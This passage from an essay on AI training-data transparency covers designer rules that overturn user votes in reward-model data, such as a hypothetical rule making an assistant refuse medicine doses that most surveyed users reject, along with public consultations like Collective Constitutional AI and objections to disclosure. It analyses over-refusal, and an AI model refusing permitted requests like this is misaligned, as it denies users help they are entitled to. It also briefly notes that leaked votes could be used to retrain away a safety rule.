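To show how the rule affects training, the company could train two small reward models, one on the original votes and one on the final labels, and test both on new votes from people choosing for themselves. A model that always favours answers without doses would match 45% of the new votes on this subject, compared with 55% for one that always favours answers with doses. The gap would show how much the rule reduces accuracy in predicting users' choices. The company would need separate evidence of the rule's benefit, such as fewer users mixing sedatives with alcohol. Arena already makes a similar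 comparison possible for its leaderboards by publishing both raw and corrected rankings.

Whether users appear to endorse a rule depends heavily on the question they are asked. Suppose that in a survey, 30% of users want the assistant to refuse to give doses of medicines, 55% want it to give a warning and then answer, and 15% want it to answer without a warning. A company could truthfully report that 85% want some protection, even though 70% reject the refusal it has adopted. The company should ask about the actual rule, show people typical answers under each alternative, and publish the question with the result. It should also report separately on the people most affected, such as those who have asked about medicines.

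### Asking the public

If people endorse a rule after hearing the reasons for it, their endorsement justifies it better than a designer's confidence does. When a rule protects people other than users, surveying a representative sample of the public has an advantage over counting users' votes, because the sample includes potential victims.

The best-known attempt to put public principles into training data is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023. About 1,000 US adults used an online platform called Polis to vote on statements about how an assistant should behave. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements of their own. Participants fell into two groups with different opinions, and the researchers looked for statements that both groups supported. They then rewrote the results as principles for Anthropic's existing training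 method. The public version shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's own constitution and put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality.

The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people rated them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. Principles from the public therefore produced a usable assistant, but the equal ratings don't show that people prefer to have a say in a model's principles, or that they would endorse how the model applied theirs.

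Designers' judgments also entered this process. The researchers wrote the first statements, removed some contributions, merged similar ones and decided how much agreement was enough. A record of those steps would matter as much as the list of principles. The project had a small effect on Anthropic's product at first. The company reported adding one of its principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution used for Claude 3.

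In 2025, OpenAI consulted more than 1,000 people from several countries to test its existing policy, the Model Spec. They ranked possible answers to prompts on contested subjects and explained their choices. OpenAI found that their rankings broadly agreed with the Spec. Where the two differed, it changed some passages of the Spec and left others alone. For example, it decided not to allow politically tailored content because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.

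In Coyne's terms, OpenAI treated the participants as evidence. Under the authority model, it would have had to accept answers it disliked. OpenAI may have been right to keep the final decision, since the targets of political manipulation also have interests at stake. But it can't then say that the public made the decision, though it can say whom it asked, what they preferred and why it did something else. It deserves credit for publishing a disagreement it didn't act on.

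Other contact with users doesn't amount to endorsement. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* describes an earlier pilot with over 1,000 users as part of OpenAI's work on measuring how well models follow the Spec. A model can follow a rule perfectly even if most people reject the rule. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that after the October revision, OpenAI asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck. Such an invitation may bring in good arguments, but the people who reply won't be representative.

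Consulting the public on general principles also doesn't settle how particular pairs should be labelled. People who agree that an assistant should "minimise harm" may disagree about the sedative case. A company could show participants a sample of the pairs whose labels its rule changed and ask whether they accept the final labels. If they accept the principle but reject many of the labels, the designers have probably applied it in a way the public didn't expect.

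### Objections to disclosure

Saving the extra fields takes little work if designers do it while they build the dataset. They can store each instruction and rule once and refer to it by number in the records. Comparison groups take more work. To estimate a guideline's effect to within about five percentage points, with 95% confidence, a company would need at most about 770 independent judgments in each group. The total of 1,540 is less than 1% of the 169,352 comparisons in Anthropic's 2022 data. But testing 50 guidelines separately would take 77,000 judgments, so it makes sense to test only those that affect the most labels or the most serious decisions. If the original votes for an old dataset no longer exist, the accurate entry is "unknown".

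Companies may object that detailed guidelines can be valuable trade secrets, which competitors could copy if they were published. In December 2025, xAI sued California over AB 2013, arguing that the law would force it to give up trade secrets. This objection is stronger for whole manuals than for a rule's purpose and the share of labels it changed. Companies have also disclosed more when pressed. Wan and colleagues report that, in the 2024 edition of the Transparency Index, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. IBM's score of 95 shows that a large company can disclose a great deal, although IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may demand more information than consumers do. Companies could show their full guidelines to independent auditors to check that the public summary is accurate.

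Recording who cast a vote could compromise people's privacy if it meant publishing names or identifiers that link many votes by the same person. Even under a pseudonym, someone's choices about religion, politics or illness can reveal a lot. For most purposes, it is enough to record whether the voter was a user, an annotator or a model, and to report other characteristics only for large groups. The conversations are often more sensitive than the votes, but a company that can't safely release the conversations can still publish the figures for each rule.

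As with the filters discussed earlier, designers have reason to keep a safety rule's triggers and the most dangerous examples private, because people might use them to get round the rule. That risk doesn't justify hiding how often the rule overturned a vote.

The original votes create a further risk because anyone who has them can undo the rule. In the invented dataset, restoring the 2,200 reversed labels and retraining would produce a model more willing to give sedative doses. That danger is small when the dose is printed on every packet, and some researchers or users may have good reasons to want such a model. But the danger could be enormous if the answers explained how to make a biological weapon, so companies should restrict access to both those answers and the votes on them. They could let vetted researchers use secure computers to test the rule's effect and publish the overall results.
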